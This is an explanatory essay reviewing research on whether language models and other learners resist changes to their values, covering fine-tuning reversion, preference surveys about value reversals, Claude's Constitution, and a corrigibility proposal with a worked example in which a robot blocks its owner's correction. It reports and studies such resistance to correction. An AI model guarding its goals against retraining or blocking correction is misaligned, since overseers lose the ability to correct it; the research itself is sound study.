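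In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues (2024) found a similar tendency to return to earlier behaviour. They saved copies of a model at successive points during fine-tuning. For every model and data set, training towards earlier behaviour was easier than training towards later behaviour. When they fine-tuned a model against its safety training, it quickly returned to the behaviour it had learned from its original training text.

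According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on this work, this happens because the original text far outweighs the data developers use for alignment. The paper also says that more deeply aligned models revert faster because they have moved further from their state after training on the original text.

The word "resist" is misleading here, because these models lost their newest values most easily. A model that guarded its present values should be hardest to change back once it had fully adopted them. Nobody told the models in either study that more training was coming, and the models had no way to affect it.

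Language models are a fairer test of whether values persist passively than of whether a learner actively guards them. Copying humans can explain which opinions a model starts with, but not why some training methods fail to shift them. That failure depends on how the model learns, so this kind of persistence requires neither human ancestry nor concern for reputation.

### Would current models accept a change to their values?

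Researchers have also asked models how they would feel about such a change. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose repeatedly between two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and used these choices to score how much each model valued each outcome. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), the 2025 study covered 500 outcomes and 23 models, and used forced choices because the results of earlier questionnaires changed with the order of the questions or the language of the prompt.

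The researchers then added outcomes in which one of the model's own preferences had reversed, so that it would prefer the kayak in future, for example. Larger models were more opposed to these reversals, especially when the original preference was strong. One would expect this if guarding values requires foresight and larger models have more of it. But larger models may also be better at reproducing what people would say. The researchers suspect that larger models have such similar values because of their training text.

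They also caution that the result does not show that models actively resist having their values changed. In the same paper, they used ordinary fine-tuning to give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

It is also unclear whether these scores measure values at all. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the statements that models had to judge and checked whether the models' preferences changed in a consistent direction. It found current models much less coherent than earlier work had suggested.

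*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models would work harder for the outcomes they prefer. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was judged the best. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer compared the pieces in pairs.

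| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Direct appeal to make an effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when asked to, but not when the reward was an outcome they had ranked highly. If a model won't improve an essay to get something it prefers, its stated dislike of losing that preference is weak evidence that it would act to keep it. Harmful outcomes were a partial exception, because the models did worse work when success would fund something that developers had probably trained them to avoid. Some of what training instils therefore does affect behaviour.

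Models also protect some values more than others, depending on the kind of challenge. According to *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), models defended self-direction when a prompt described it negatively, but gave it lower priority when a prompt pressured them. Testing only one of these challenges could lead to the wrong conclusion about whether models guard self-direction.

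### What developers reward

Developers deliberately train some steadiness into AI systems. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. *Claude's Constitution* says that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes how Claude behaves. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) quotes a passage expressing the hope that Claude will interpret itself in ways that help it to be "stable and existentially secure". If a Claude model keeps to its values when a user argues against them, it may simply be doing what Anthropic trained it to do.

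Under the constitution, Claude should also not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. Anthropic therefore wants a model that resists some attempts to change it and accepts others, depending on who makes them. Goal preservation predicts a different pattern, because an agent that planned from its own values would object to a change because of its effects, whether the change came from a user or from the developer.

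*Claude's Constitution*, a guide to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment in which Anthropic showed its constitution for Claude to four Claude models and asked each model 25 times whether it endorsed the document. Even unanimous endorsement would be hard to interpret. Because Anthropic uses the constitution in training, the models could be giving a considered judgement or repeating what they had learned to say. A more informative experiment would compare two models that learned from the same text, only one of which was then trained for steadiness.

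### Learners without human text

Little evidence comes from capable learners that have never seen human writing. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, mastered chess by playing against itself, but nothing in a game of chess would let it foresee a change to its goals, let alone prevent one.

Other researchers work with agents in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) argues that many partly learned goals give an agent a reason to avoid further updates, and proposes a way to remove that reason. Under this proposal, the agent scores each action by the reward it would expect if it could prevent updates without losing any reward, and it pursues only the immediate score.

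As a rough illustration, suppose the litter robot would clear 100 pieces of litter if it kept its current goal and 90 if its owner corrected it. Blocking the correction would take as long as clearing 2 pieces.

| Action | Score with an ordinary goal | Score with the altered goal |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the correction | 90 | 100 |
| Block the correction | 98 | 98 |

With an ordinary goal, the robot blocks the correction. With the altered goal, it scores blocking and allowing the correction as if no update would follow either one. Blocking then only wastes time, so the robot allows the correction. Agents with goals of this kind accepted correction in gridworlds, and so did language models when Hudson described such goals in a prompt.

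Hudson's result shows that a learner can pursue outcomes without guarding its goal. But Hudson designed the goals for that purpose, so the result doesn't show what such agents would do by default. Agents in gridworlds also understand far less about themselves than a parent considering a pill does. An informative test would use an agent that learned from reward alone, came to understand its own training, and had a chance to interfere with it.

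### Does only a learned trait carry over to machines?

Human resistance to value change is a reason to expect the same resistance in trained AI systems only if people learn it. But a machine could have or lack this trait whether people evolved it or learned it.

| Origin in people | Why a machine might guard its values | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved | It copies people, or developers favour it for similar reasons | It learns without human text and without social incentives |
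| Learned | It has the foresight, self-knowledge and concern for the future that guarding requires | It lacks one of these, or its training rewards accepting correction |

Lehr and colleagues argue that AI systems can acquire human-like drives by imitation, and that such drives "need not evolve at all" in a machine that learns from human language. They are replying to commentators who argue that AI systems won't develop these drives because they never faced the pressures that produced them in people. The GPT-4o experiment is shaky support for this reply, but the reply is sound, because a learner can pick up a behavior without having faced the pressures that first produced it.

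Training one model on another's answers can also pass on traits unintentionally. Liu and colleagues had "teacher" models with political and other preferences answer questions on common sense, general knowledge and mathematics, none of which asked for opinions. They then trained smaller "student" models on the answers. In every combination they tried, students of a teacher that leaned towards one group agreed with that group more than students of the opposite teacher did. The researchers were studying opinions rather than resistance to value change, but their result shows that removing every story about resisting change from a model's training data might not be enough to keep the trait out.

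Similar incentives could have the same effect as copying. A company whose AI agent breaks its promises will lose customers, so developers have a reason to train agents that keep them. According to the commitment theory, selection favored people who kept their promises for a similar reason. But customers may also want an agent that its developer can correct, so commercial pressure could produce promise-keeping without any resistance to retraining.

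AI models could also pick up human traits that make them guard their values less. If Byrnes is right that Approval Reward makes people relaxed about changing, a model could copy that attitude without having the reward itself.

Human resistance to value change is no more certain to appear in AI systems if it is learned than if it evolved, because a machine can learn from reward and still lack the foresight it needs to guard its values. Even a machine with that foresight may accept a change to its values because its training has made it value human oversight.

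That acceptance might not last, however. If Ji and colleagues' findings apply to it, later training on an unrelated task could erode it and bring back attitudes from the text the model was first trained on, including those of people who refuse to change.
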